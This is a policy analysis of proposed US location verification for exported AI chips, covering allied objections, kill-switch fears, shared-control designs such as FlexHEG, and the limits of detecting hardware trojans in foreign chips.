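In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary published by the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2026) argues that timing signals can show which country a chip is in without sending any other data about its user. CAIS Action Fund puts the accuracy at about 50 miles and points out that operators already collect much more revealing information, such as each GPU's power consumption, which could show when a company trains its models.

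That comparison is only partly convincing, because an operator that measures its own power use decides who sees the figures, while a location check sends information to someone else. The campaigners disagree about who would receive it. CAIS Action Fund says that companies would keep the data and notify the government only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Conklin writes that the bureau would have to "continuously monitor the millions of data points" that the system collects every day. The June amendment is compatible with both arrangements, since it allows Commerce to keep a record of every exported chip and to require companies to supply the information.

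Conklin's version would be considerably harder for an ally to accept because he also wants the bureau to monitor which foreign companies use cloud services that run on tracked chips. A German cloud company might not mind Washington knowing that it has 5,000 GPUs near Frankfurt, but it would probably object much more to sharing its customer list. Buyers who agreed to the modest version would want some assurance that Conklin's would not follow.

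The strongest part of the case is the claim that the technology already exists, since recent Nvidia chips would need only new firmware. When Dorsey wrote in May 2026, Nvidia's location service was optional, and Dorsey wanted the government to make something like it mandatory. Six months later, Nvidia made the service compulsory for foreign neoclouds. The software may be much the same, but those customers can no longer decline it and remain in good standing with their main supplier. CAIS Action Fund had reassured buyers by quoting Nvidia's statement that software features "controlled by the user" are not hardware backdoors, but that reassurance is weaker when the supplier requires the user to leave the feature on.

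Operators have their own reasons to track chips. They need to find stolen or misplaced equipment, and a company under suspicion may want to prove its innocence. GeoComply's chief executive, Kip Levin, told NBC News that location verification "gives legitimate buyers a way to prove compliance". Even a critic of the bill, writing in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, accepts that companies have "valid commercial reasons" to use location verification. Nvidia's software covered more than 100,000 GPUs by the time the company announced the new requirement, so some customers evidently found it useful or at least tolerable. But that is fewer than the 140,000 chips that smugglers supposedly took to China in one year. An operator that only wants to locate its own machines can also keep an inventory without reporting to anyone.

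GeoComply and the American Security Fund offer a precedent from finance. The US Treasury's sanctions office recommends that online financial companies use location data to avoid serving people in sanctioned countries, and American authorities have fined financial institutions billions of dollars for sanctions breaches of this kind. This suggests that private companies will tolerate location checks as a condition of doing business. It is weaker evidence about governments, because a bank that checks its customers' locations does not have to tell Washington where its own computers are.

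### Do the limits on kill switches settle the matter?

CAIS Action Fund tells buyers that the bill bans kill switches, but the June amendment does not ban them or mechanisms that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. It only refrains from ordering Commerce to require them.

If the June wording became law in December 2026, a government that chose American chips in 2027 might not know until the end of 2033 what conditions would come with its later purchases. Commerce would have until December 2028 to complete its first review of enhanced mechanisms, and the last annual review would be due in December 2031. Commerce would then have up to two years after each review to impose new requirements.

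Buyers get some protection for chips they already own. Enhanced mechanisms would apply only to later exports and transfers, so a cluster already running in Munich would not need them unless its owner transferred the chips to another user. That is a fairly good answer to buyers who worry that Congress is ordering a kill switch for today's chips, but it only postpones the problem for those who worry about what a later administration might demand for the next generation.

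### Who gains and who loses

The bargain is worth most to buyers that Washington currently doubts, provided that Washington keeps its side.

| Buyer | Licence for advanced chips? | Possible gain from verification | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian-owned operator | Yes, since 19 November 2026 | A stronger licence application, or eventually no licence | Commerce may record its chips' location and user |
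| American-owned operator in Malaysia | No, if it qualifies for the exclusion | Little | Little, since it may be able to certify its own inventory |
| Operator in the Gulf | Yes | Better terms for large orders | Close scrutiny of its customers and ties to China |
| German or Japanese company | Usually no | Some protection against a future licence requirement | New checks on purchases that are now fairly simple |
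| German or Japanese defence ministry | Usually no | Almost nothing | Auditors, or a landmark inside a closed network |

Malaysia has a great deal at stake because it has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (AsiaOne, 2026). Even before the November rule came out, banking executives said that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled (Teoh, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, 2026). A Malaysian developer would almost certainly agree to answer pings if that restored its financing.

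On 1 December 2026 the Malaysian government also asked Washington for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips, because its own records were too poor to enforce the new rules, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). This is some of the best evidence for the optimistic view, since a host state is asking to share in the tracking. But Washington had already restricted Malaysia's supply, so the request fits reluctant compliance at least as well as acceptance. Neither version of the bill requires Commerce to share its records with host states. Sharing them would make the bargain more attractive to Malaysia, although American investigators might worry about leaks to smugglers.

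The November rule did not add Germany or Japan to the licensing list, and Nvidia says it has always supported "first and best access" for customers in the United States and allied countries. German and Japanese buyers already have access, and verification might help them keep it. Buyers in Singapore and Thailand did not need licences under the old rules either, and a German or Japanese government could reasonably want a record of passed checks in case smugglers moved their business to its territory.

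Both countries also gain if China's armed forces get fewer chips. Japan, which has its own restrictions on chip-related exports to China, has a particularly direct interest. But most of that benefit would come from checks in the countries where smugglers operate now. Checks in Osaka would help mainly by stopping smugglers from moving there once smuggling through Malaysia became too difficult. That is a reasonable argument for including allies, but Japan would be accepting a burden for the sake of the whole system, with no promise of better access for Japanese buyers.

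## The case that allies would resist

A location check may have political drawbacks for a buyer even if it adds very little expense or computing time. Miles Kellerman, who writes the newsletter False Positive, makes this argument most directly. In *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, he describes chip tracking and remote shutdown as "an enormous transfer of power to one actor: America".

Kellerman borrows the idea of "weaponized interdependence" from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. When many countries depend on a network that runs through a few hubs, a state that controls a hub can spy on the others or cut them off if they have no comparable hub of their own. Kellerman puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip design market at 70% to 95%, so almost every buyer would receive whatever functions Nvidia built in.

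Washington has already used its position in chip technology this way. In August 2020 it restricted foreign-made chips for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, if their manufacture involved American software or technology. Companies in Taiwan and South Korea risked losing American software and equipment if they kept supplying Huawei, and Huawei's chip supply suffered badly. Those restrictions affected only future deliveries, whereas an off switch would also affect chips the buyer had already installed. Even an ally that doesn't expect the current administration to use that power has to consider later ones, because its defence ministry may run a cluster through several American elections.

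American industry makes a similar argument, but the main harm it describes is lost sales. The Semiconductor Industry Association warns in its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) that "complex, costly, and unproven" features could undermine global trust in American chips. Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), another trade association, argues in DQIndia that a mandate would push "the very countries that should be core customers" towards other suppliers.

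Most of the organisations making this case have a commercial interest in it. The Semiconductor Industry Association represents 99% of the American chip industry by revenue, as its vice president Isaacs (2025) told the Senate. ITI's members sell chips, data centres and cloud services. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law has the tax status that American law gives to business leagues. It hosts the Cybersecurity Coalition, whose founders included Intel, Microsoft, Cisco and Oracle, according to Defense Daily's *Cybersecurity Technology Providers Launch Policy Coalition*. Kellerman and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, don't sell chips, though CSIS accepts corporate donations.

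Chip companies know their customers and would lose a lot of money if those customers left, so their warnings deserve some weight. But they earn as much from a chip that ends up in China as from one that stays in Malaysia, and they would rather not police their buyers. ITI expects allies to resist but thinks their existing worries about the security and privacy of American technology are "unfounded", a predictable view for an association of technology sellers.

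### Is tracking feasible?

The industry's claim that tracking may be infeasible has become less credible. According to Newsroom America, Representative Foster told MIT Technology Review on 12 November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, probably understood what they were telling him. CAIS Action Fund says Nvidia had already called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop".

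Eighteen days after Foster's interview, Nvidia announced that foreign neoclouds would have to use Fleet Intelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that Bloomberg described the announcement as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls. Nvidia was under heavy pressure at the time. The day after the announcement, House lawmakers questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours, according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. The decision is therefore weak evidence that Nvidia thinks its customers don't mind tracking, since it may have feared Congress more than losing some of those customers.

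But the decision is strong evidence that the software is feasible, because Nvidia would be unlikely to require software it thought could not work. Huang told senators in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that the company had "developed and deployed" Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling.

Cost is not a serious obstacle either. Designing a leading AI chip costs at least $500 million, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The highest estimate for landmark servers is $12.5 million a year, or at most 2.5% of that.

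Some technical doubts remain. The association objected to "blanket mandates" for "on-chip mechanisms", while Nvidia's software requirement applies to only one class of customer. CSIS notes that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, which is another innocent reason a chip might not answer a ping. It also says that major changes to chip design take two to three years. That delay would apply to tamper-resistant hardware but not to a software update.

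The episode damages the industry's credibility, so its forecasts of how allies will behave deserve somewhat less weight. But the episode does not show that allies would welcome tracking, and a government that dislikes the idea has more reason to object if tracking works. Critics usually combine four objections that each depend on different facts.

### Attack by outsiders

A hacker or a hostile state might use the mechanism against the buyer. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, made this argument in an August 2025 post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. China's internet regulator had just summoned the company over alleged backdoors. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) describes the post as an attempt to reassure regulators and the public.

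Reber argues that a secure system needs several layers of protection, so that no single flaw can bring it down. He says a kill switch would put the same flaw in every chip and be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law adds that American and allied governments would use the same chips, so an attacker who found one weakness could exploit it in many sensitive systems. Older chips might keep the weakness for years.

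This objection holds only if the mechanism gives an attacker something they could not easily get otherwise. An off switch clearly does, because a stolen signing key might be enough to stop thousands of chips in hospitals and ministries.

A location check is much less dangerous, because it cannot slow or stop a chip. The main risk comes from the software around the check, which must exchange messages with servers outside the data centre and may contain bugs. Monitoring software is also an attractive target, because it runs on so many machines. In 2020 investigators found that hackers had hidden malicious code in an update to network-monitoring software from SolarWinds, an American company. Up to 18,000 customers had installed the update, including US government departments.

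CAIS Action Fund replies that adding location to the data chips already transmit would be a minimal change. For facilities that stay offline, it suggests on-site audits instead. Audits would largely remove the hacking risk for a classified cluster, but the host state would have to admit the auditors.

Both Nvidia and the Center cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt phone calls while keeping a way for the government to listen in. In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw that let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. The Center mistakenly says the flaw allowed "unauthorized access" through the backdoor. Clipper is therefore a better warning to American officials who expect smugglers to leave a mechanism alone than to buyers who fear hackers. But its commercial failure is relevant to whether buyers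 would accept a mechanism. The Center says that only one commercial phone ever included the chip.

### Leaked secrets

Even a mechanism that works as designed could also give the US government more information than allies want it to have. Kellerman expects the government to be able to obtain location data even if no law creates a central database, because it could subpoena the exporters. Nvidia has since made a subpoena less necessary. It says Fleet Intelligence lets customers verify the identity and location of their products "for BIS audits" (audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security). Huang also told senators that the company was "firmly committed to sharing information" with the US government about smuggling.

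This matters only if the reports contain something the buyer wants to keep secret. Most commercial data centres are easy to find, and their owners often announce how many chips they have bought. An intelligence agency may want to hide both where its chips are and how many it has. A record showing that 4,000 advanced chips had gone to a small town with a military base would be valuable to a foreign government, even if it revealed nothing about what the chips were doing.

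Supporters of the bill reply that location checks do not collect user data, according to CSIS. That should reassure a car manufacturer worried about its designs, but it does little to reassure the intelligence agency, which wants to keep the cluster's existence secret.

Commercial secrets would be at much greater risk if the chips reported their workloads. In March 2026, ITI objected to the bill's mention of "workload verification methods", arguing that "even alluding to" such a requirement would worry governments and private companies in friendly countries. Huizenga's June amendment removed the phrase, but a later Congress could restore it.

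### From location to shutdown

A buyer with no objection to a location check might still refuse it because of what could follow. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law fears that the 2025 bill's study of ways to modify illicitly acquired chips could lead to a mandatory kill switch. As evidence of interest in the idea, it cites January 2024 proposals from RAND and CNAS. Besides its licensing scheme, RAND suggested chips that can communicate only with certain other chips. CNAS proposed on-chip mechanisms that would also have users report processing data to manufacturers.

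For this to happen, suppliers would need the technical means, and the US government would need the legal authority and the desire to use them. Suppliers already have much of the means because they sign the firmware. The legal authority is uncertain because the June amendment neither requires nor forbids kill switches.

Foster provides the best evidence of the desire. He supports the act in Congress but wants to go well beyond location checks. In 2025 Reuters reported that he was planning a bill to track chips and prevent those without a proper export licence from starting up. The Chip Security Act requires only checks for diversion, but in the same November 2026 interview he said that he would introduce stricter legislation in the new year. Advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate, and a check would confirm the licence before a chip could connect.

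Some supporters outside Congress have similar ideas. Kellerman quotes a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in which a chip that enters an unauthorised area could "automatically deactivate or limit its functionality". Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety, whose Action Fund tells buyers that the Chip Security Act bans kill switches. A foreign ministry would probably notice both positions, even though supporting a limited law now is consistent with wanting a stronger one later.

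Location checks may also create pressure for more intrusive checks. Officials who catch smugglers but keep missing people who use the chips remotely will want to know who is using each chip and for what.

One good reply is that Congress has so far moved in the other direction, since the June amendment is much less intrusive than the 2025 bill. Foster is only one member of Congress, and his next bill may not advance. Another good reply is that refusing location checks would give a buyer little protection against an off switch, because a supplier that controls the firmware could add one even if the chip had never responded to a location check.

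A mandate would still make an off switch easier to introduce. It would give Commerce a record of where chips are, a routine for identifying chips that fail their checks, and a reason to ask what should happen to them. Kellerman thinks Washington could plausibly order companies to disable chips remotely during a war. The wording of today's bill cannot rule that out, so an ally worried about this would need a commitment that a later administration could not easily reverse.

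### Rivals that look neutral

The last objection is that buyers may turn to other suppliers even if nobody misuses the mechanism. CSIS argues that built-in controls could help chip companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel, because buyers may see their products as "less politically encumbered". ITI expects Chinese companies to advertise their chips as "tracking-free". CSIS also notes that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying American F-35 fighter jets, partly because of US control through embedded software.

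Buyers would leave only if a rival offered chips that were good enough and seemed freer of foreign control. European chips may be less independent than they look, because a French designer would probably use American design software and a factory with American equipment. Washington can restrict such chips too, as it did with Huawei's in 2020. A Chinese chip would free the buyer from American tracking but leave it dependent on a Chinese company for firmware. Few NATO defence ministries would consider that neutral, though a private cloud company in a country with no military ties to Washington might.

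ITI says that some allies have banned government use of certain American software, and that some have told American vendors they "need not apply" for contracts. These decisions came before any tracking mandate, so tracking did not cause them, but they suggest that a mandate would arrive when some allied customers already want to buy less from the United States.

The six security companies that back the bill, and would probably profit from it, predict instead that verification would reassure customers and bring "increased sales" and "greater access to new markets", according to NBC News.

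Even a buyer that wanted to leave its supplier could not do so quickly. Kellerman reports that the European Union has committed €43 billion to help raise its share of global chip manufacturing from 10% to 20% by 2030, but that estimates put its 2030 share at only 11.7%. Those figures cover all kinds of chips, and advanced AI chips are among the hardest to design and make. A European government that objected to tracking in 2027 would therefore probably keep buying from Nvidia while spending more on alternatives. Kellerman expects America's power over chips to fade if competitors catch up, and thinks China could do so in the not-too-distant future.

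## The case for acceptance only under shared control

A government could agree with Kellerman that chip tracking transfers power to one actor and still accept a mechanism that several states controlled together. On this third view, a German ministry might be willing to report where its chips were, or even how much computing it had done, because it would know exactly what data the chips sent out and could block changes it disliked.

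The fullest proposal of this kind is flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. David Dalrymple of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, originated the concept. *flexHEG* (Dalrymple 2025) presents it as a way to secure hardware without losing the owner's trust or opening a channel for covert surveillance. ARIA commissioned three reports on the idea, all dated April 2025. James Petrie, who also designed the off switch made of thousands of security blocks, and Onni Aarne, who co-wrote the IAPS study of location checks, were the main authors. They wrote mostly about agreements between rival powers, and neither represents a government that buys chips, so their reports are better evidence of what engineers could build than of what allies would accept.

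### How FlexHEG would work

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding two parts to each AI chip or small group of chips. The first is a "guarantee processor", a small separate computer between the AI chip and the outside world that could read everything going into and out of the chip and some of its internal state. The second is a tamper-proof enclosure around both the chip and the processor. If someone broke in, the enclosure would erase the secret keys, and it could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The tamper-detection circuit would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

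Suppose a state laboratory wants to show that it has not used more than 10²⁵ operations to train any model. An ordinary usage meter would send the laboratory's totals to the verifier. With FlexHEG, the guarantee processors would exchange encrypted messages, work out how many operations went into each model, and sign a single statement that no model exceeded the limit, without revealing the counts to the verifier.

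Adding up the operations done by several chips is difficult because the same work can be counted twice. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the example of a chip that does 2,000 operations and passes the result to a second chip, which does 1,000 more and sends it back with a total of 3,000. If the first chip adds that total to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000 instead of 3,000. The processors therefore need a log of which chip did which work.

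The guarantee processor's design would be open source, as it is small and simple enough to publish without revealing the AI chip's trade secrets. An earlier report, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues' *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024), also rules out "phoning home" unless the owner has reviewed the message and given permission. The device could work in a facility with no outside connection, which would suit a defence ministry much better than a mechanism that relies on pings.

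FlexHEG could be used only to verify claims, in which case the chip's owner could refuse a request and face any diplomatic or commercial consequences. It could also enforce rules set by anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. To keep the rules current, the processor might require an update every three months and block the chip without one. An enforcing FlexHEG would therefore work as an off switch, although several governments might have to agree on how to use it.

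The design also would not fully meet a buyer's needs. The guarantee processor is mainly meant to check on the operator, while an ally worried about its supplier wants to check on the AI chip. Because the processor sits on the data path, it could probably stop a shutdown command from reaching the chip, but it could do little about a timer already hidden inside the chip. Nvidia would still sign the AI chip's own firmware, so states would have to bring that firmware under joint approval or continue to trust Nvidia.

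### What states would need before they trusted it

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) argues that publishing the design would not be enough, because reviewers can miss a weakness hidden on purpose. It cites speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. Governments could reduce this risk by designing the parts together and justifying every choice to one another.

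Two blocs that don't fully trust each other could each supply a guarantee processor for the same device, which would run only while the two processors gave matching outputs. Neither bloc could exploit a backdoor alone, and a country outside both could rely on the device as long as it didn't expect them to collude. Aarne and Petrie suggest that duplication might raise the added cost from 5% to 10%. But either bloc could stop the other's chips by making its own processor disagree. Aarne and Petrie also suggest using three processors with a majority vote, which would avoid that problem at a higher cost.

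States would also have to trust the factory. Each bloc would keep representatives there, and independent laboratories would test the guarantee processors. Inspectors would take perhaps one in every thousand finished devices for much more thorough examination. If an attacker had altered 1,000 devices, the chance that inspectors would pick at least one of them is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If 3,000 devices have been altered, the chance that a sample includes at least one is 95%, but if only 100 have been altered, it is about 10%, and the inspectors would still have to recognise the alteration. Sampling would therefore be a poor defence against someone who wanted to compromise a single ministry's cluster. Aarne and Petrie propose assigning devices to customers at random, so that an attacker could not choose which ministry received the altered ones.

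An international body would run all this. It would keep registers of AI chips, data centres and chip factories, and would inspect sites at random, because Aarne and Petrie don't expect the first enclosures to be perfect. This is much more intrusive than the Chip Security Act. An ally that disliked having its chips on a Commerce Department list would have to accept a longer list and more inspectors. In return, it would help run the body that kept the list, and the same inspectors would visit American data centres.

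The rules would change only if every member of a small group of major states or blocs approved. Smaller countries might share a seat, so Germany would probably be represented by a European bloc. A veto protects each member from the others, but it also lets one member block an update until the old rules expire and everyone's chips stop working. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let some fraction of the group extend the old rules. If the group had three members and required a majority, two could still threaten the third.

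### An agreement among chip-producing states

States could also share control of the chip supply. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to countries that failed to meet the safeguards of a new International AI Agency. The treaty similarly restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that don't meet the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

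Only a few governments would need to take part at first, because the key companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each good that nuclear suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. A buyer also couldn't stockpile chips and then ignore the rules for long, because newer generations would soon make its stock outdated.

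Belfield sets out four phases:

1. Members give each advanced chip a unique identity and record transfers in a registry, which could begin with reports from just six companies.
2. Suppliers keep a record of who is responsible for each chip, and auditors check it at random.
3. Members require hardware features, which could include location verification, limits on networking, control by several parties, and remote enforcement.
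4. Members withhold chips from countries outside the International AI Agency's system.

Belfield's agreement would let a chip-producing ally such as Japan negotiate the rules, whereas under the Chip Security Act the Commerce Department writes them and Japan can lobby Washington but has no vote. The agreement would also require the United States to track its own chips and regulate its own AI companies to the same standard, while the act's rules don't apply to chips inside the United States. Japan could also make its cooperation on chipmaking equipment depend on American compliance.

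Importers outside the group of five producers, such as France and the United Arab Emirates, would gain much less. The Emirates would have less room to bargain with five suppliers acting together than it has with Washington alone, because it could not play one supplier off against another. Belfield accepts that critics may see an unfair divide, as they do with the nuclear treaty, and that the Emirates and Saudi Arabia "could chafe" if they lost access. The conditions are also more demanding than a location check, since an importing country would need an agency-approved system for regulating advanced AI.

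### Why would Washington share control?

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a country enforcing its own export controls doesn't need a mechanism that other countries trust. They add only that such trust would probably help trade. This is a serious problem for the third view, because Congress wants the mechanisms for enforcing export controls. Sharing control would also slow enforcement. Commerce can now respond by itself if smugglers find a new route, but under joint rules it would have to persuade the other members first.

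Their main argument that states would keep to a shared system is about two rivals racing to build powerful AI. In their simple model, the agreement is stable if three conditions hold. Both sides must believe that an uncontrolled race has at least a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. Whichever side breaks the agreement first must have at most a 75% chance of winning the race. Neither side can value winning much more than the existing balance of power (in their example, 1.5 times as much). Germany is not in such a race with the United States, so the model gives the United States no reason to share control with Germany.

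A better reason is that American export controls already depend on cooperation from the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, as Belfield points out. Those governments could ask for a vote in exchange for continuing to cooperate. Washington might also prefer to offer one while its position is strong, if it expects competitors to catch up. Neither reason applies to Malaysia, which has far less to withhold.

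Petrie and colleagues' 2025 overview sketches a path in which companies first improve chip security for commercial reasons, and the United States then requires the new features for some exports. Governments take joint control only later, after becoming convinced that AI is dangerous enough to need it, perhaps because of a serious incident. On this path, buyers would first have to accept a mechanism under American control, with no guarantee that the United States would ever share control.

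### Development time and funding

Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027. They estimate it would take two to four years if engineers can add it to existing hardware or install it through firmware, so a full project that began now would finish between late 2028 and late 2030. If chipmakers have to build it in, changing their designs would take one to four years, and the older chips would remain useful for advanced AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, which extends the range to between mid-2030 and late 2034. Coding agents have improved a great deal since these estimates and should speed up the software work, but they do much less to speed up the manufacture and replacement of chips. Belfield thinks the international institutions could take years or decades.

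The known prototypes are modest. In August 2024 a team was building a demonstration from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit and did not intend it to meet the full security requirements. By April 2025 there was a prototype that monitored a chip by measuring its power use in detail. It is unclear how far developers have got since then.

The tamper-resistant enclosure may be one of the hardest parts for operators to accept. Companies have made such enclosures for small security devices for decades, but AI chips produce far more heat and need frequent repairs. Petrie and Aarne cite a Meta training run on 16,000 H100 chips that was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or nearly nine times a day. Hardware faults caused most of the unexpected interruptions. An operator would not want to break a seal, or lose a chip, whenever a part failed.

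Petrie and Aarne put the cost of a major independent project at $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for its four parts add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining them into a working system. The project would be cheap compared with designing a leading AI chip, but the money has come mainly from donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists $4.1 million from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the entrepreneur Blake Borgeson and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, which closed in June 2025, offered another $2 million to $10 million for FlexHEG and other mechanisms. Even if Longview's full $10 million had gone to FlexHEG, the total would be about $14 million, close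 to the bottom of Petrie and Aarne's range.

Longview Philanthropy says that hidden backdoors "could be a significant barrier to trust", but it did not prioritize direct work on detecting them. A foreign buyer would probably want this problem solved more than any other. ARIA's reports show some interest from within an allied government, although commissioning reports is a much smaller commitment than buying the hardware.

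Money alone would not be enough, because outside developers can't sign a chip's firmware. Petrie and Aarne think outside developers should start with the network interface controller, the part that connects a chip to the rest of the cluster. Operators can sometimes replace it, and Amazon was already using its own in some Nvidia systems. A European company could in principle make one that European governments trusted, but installing it in large data centres would require substantial help from their operators or the chip designers.

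### Do allies need all of this?

Allied states probably wouldn't accept AI chips with built-in governance mechanisms from a foreign supplier. Petrie and colleagues say that simpler methods, such as inspections and intelligence work, could make FlexHEG "entirely unnecessary" between states that trust each other enough. Longview Philanthropy thinks ordinary companies that aren't trying to break the rules can be checked without special hardware, and that openly defiant states probably can't be stopped from tampering. The hardware is most useful against those who would cheat only if they expected to get away with it, a description that fits a smuggling front in Malaysia much better than a German university.

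The enclosure mainly protects whoever sets the rules from the operator. Allies worry more about the supplier, and their protection comes from the open design, the oversight of production and the joint approval of changes. A version for allies could therefore keep those three safeguards and leave out most of the enclosure.

Shared control of location verification could be quite modest and would not need a new chip. The host state, or a body that both governments trusted, could run the landmark servers and receive the same results as Commerce. The operator could read every message before it left the data centre. Usage metering would benefit more from the full design, because a signed statement that a total is below a limit reveals much less than the total itself.

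Shared control would make the biggest difference to an off switch, but much would depend on the voting rule. If every member had to sign a licence, each one could shut down a German cluster by refusing. Aarne and Petrie describe an alternative in which a signature from any one member is enough, so the cluster would stop only if all of them refused. Germany could accept this rule much more easily if it, or a European bloc it trusted, were one of the members. But then Washington could not disable a smuggled chip while any other member was still willing to license it.

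## Can a buyer check a foreign chip for hidden functions?

Shared control is worth little unless the buyer, or an inspector it trusts, can confirm that a chip does what its supplier says and nothing more. When a supplier declares a mechanism such as a location check, it provides documentation, and the buyer can watch the check's traffic and limit its use by contract. A hardware trojan, by contrast, is a malicious change made to a chip's circuit during design or manufacture. It is hidden from the buyer and may do nothing for years.

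A buyer who accepts a declared mechanism still has good reason to worry about a trojan. A location check sends the chip a stream of outside messages, and a trojan could activate on one particular message among thousands of routine ones. A buyer who fears that an off switch might be added later also could not tell whether the chip already had a hidden one until somebody used it.

Nobody has conclusively documented a hardware trojan in real use, according to HiPEAC's *Cybersecurity integrity of hardware supply chains*. There are rumours. Tatum's *Exploration of Digital Circuits and Transistor-Level Testing in the DARPA TRUST Program* (2015) repeats one about a Syrian radar that failed to warn of an air strike in 2007. A good trojan would be hard to discover, so the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that none exist. It also means the public evidence on detection comes from trojans that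 researchers made themselves.

### Testing from the outside

The cheapest check is functional testing, which means giving the chip inputs and seeing whether it returns the right outputs. It needs only the chip and its specification. Manufacturers use it to find faults, which tend to show up in ordinary use. A trojan normally has a trigger, the condition that sets it off, and its maker can choose a condition that ordinary use will almost never produce. Suppose the trigger is a single 64-bit number. A tester that tried a billion numbers a second would need this long to try them all:

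2⁶⁴ ÷ 10⁹ per second ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁰ seconds ≈ 585 years

*A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) shows how little circuitry a trigger needs. Yang and colleagues added one gate (a basic logic element) to the design of a small processor and had chips made from it. The gate took up less than 0.08% of the chip's area. A program that repeated an unusual operation quickly enough would set it off and gain full privileges on the processor. The attack worked on all ten chips they tested, at temperatures from −25°C to 100°C, and five ordinary benchmark programs never set it off. Five programs is a small sample, but Yang and colleagues expect a similar attack to be even harder to detect in a more complex processor.

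Researchers are still trying to improve this kind of testing. *COVERT* (2026) describes a way to test off-the-shelf hardware, which is what a foreign buyer has, by statistically activating events inside the processor. Such methods can make a test more likely to set off a rare trigger, but they can't show that no trigger exists.

Side-channel comparison looks for physical traces of a trojan, such as extra power use or slower signals. It can work without setting the trojan off, but it usually needs a "golden chip" that the tester knows to be clean. Yang and colleagues' processor drew 17 to 24 milliwatts while running benchmarks, and the readings varied by up to 3 microwatts either way. In simulation, the trojan's trigger drew at most half a microwatt, less than the variation in the readings. An H100 can draw 700 watts, more than a billion times as much as the trigger.

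Testers can make small differences easier to see by putting the chip under stress. *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports high accuracy and few false alarms from combining short-term ageing effects with overclocking (running a circuit faster than its rated speed). The tested designs, which included an encryption circuit, used a 14-nanometre technology and were far smaller than an AI chip.

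On a conference slide about golden chips, which are trusted reference chips used to check others, Becker (2013) asked, "How to get it?" If a rogue employee at TSMC had altered a few chips in a batch, the buyer could look for the ones that behaved differently from the rest. But if Nvidia had put a hidden function in the design, every chip would contain it, so comparing them would not reveal it.

### Comparing a chip with its design

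A buyer can check more directly by stripping away part of the chip, photographing the circuit with an electron microscope and comparing the images with the layout, the file the factory uses to make the chip. The buyer must have the layout, and the process destroys the chip.

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Kison and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the few tests of this method with public data. The team had the design files for four chips from successive manufacturing generations. They couldn't alter the finished chips, so one researcher altered the design files instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. The others then looked for differences between the chips and the files without knowing what or where they were. The researcher had made ten changes per chip, affecting 40 of about 3.4 million logic cells (the small standard circuits that make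 up a chip) across the four chips.

| Generation | Changes found | False alarms | Area imaged | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 10 of 10 | 136 | 2.09 mm² | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 10 of 10 | 6 | 1.85 mm² | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 10 of 10 | 15 | 1.05 mm² | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 7 of 10 | 360 | 0.96 mm² | 36 hours |

Puschner and colleagues found 37 of the 40 changes, with 517 false alarms. All three missed changes replaced one kind of cell with another. They found every added cell on all four chips. This weakens Yang and colleagues' argument that imaging would probably miss their gate because it looks like its neighbours. An inspector with the layout would notice a gate where the design has none.

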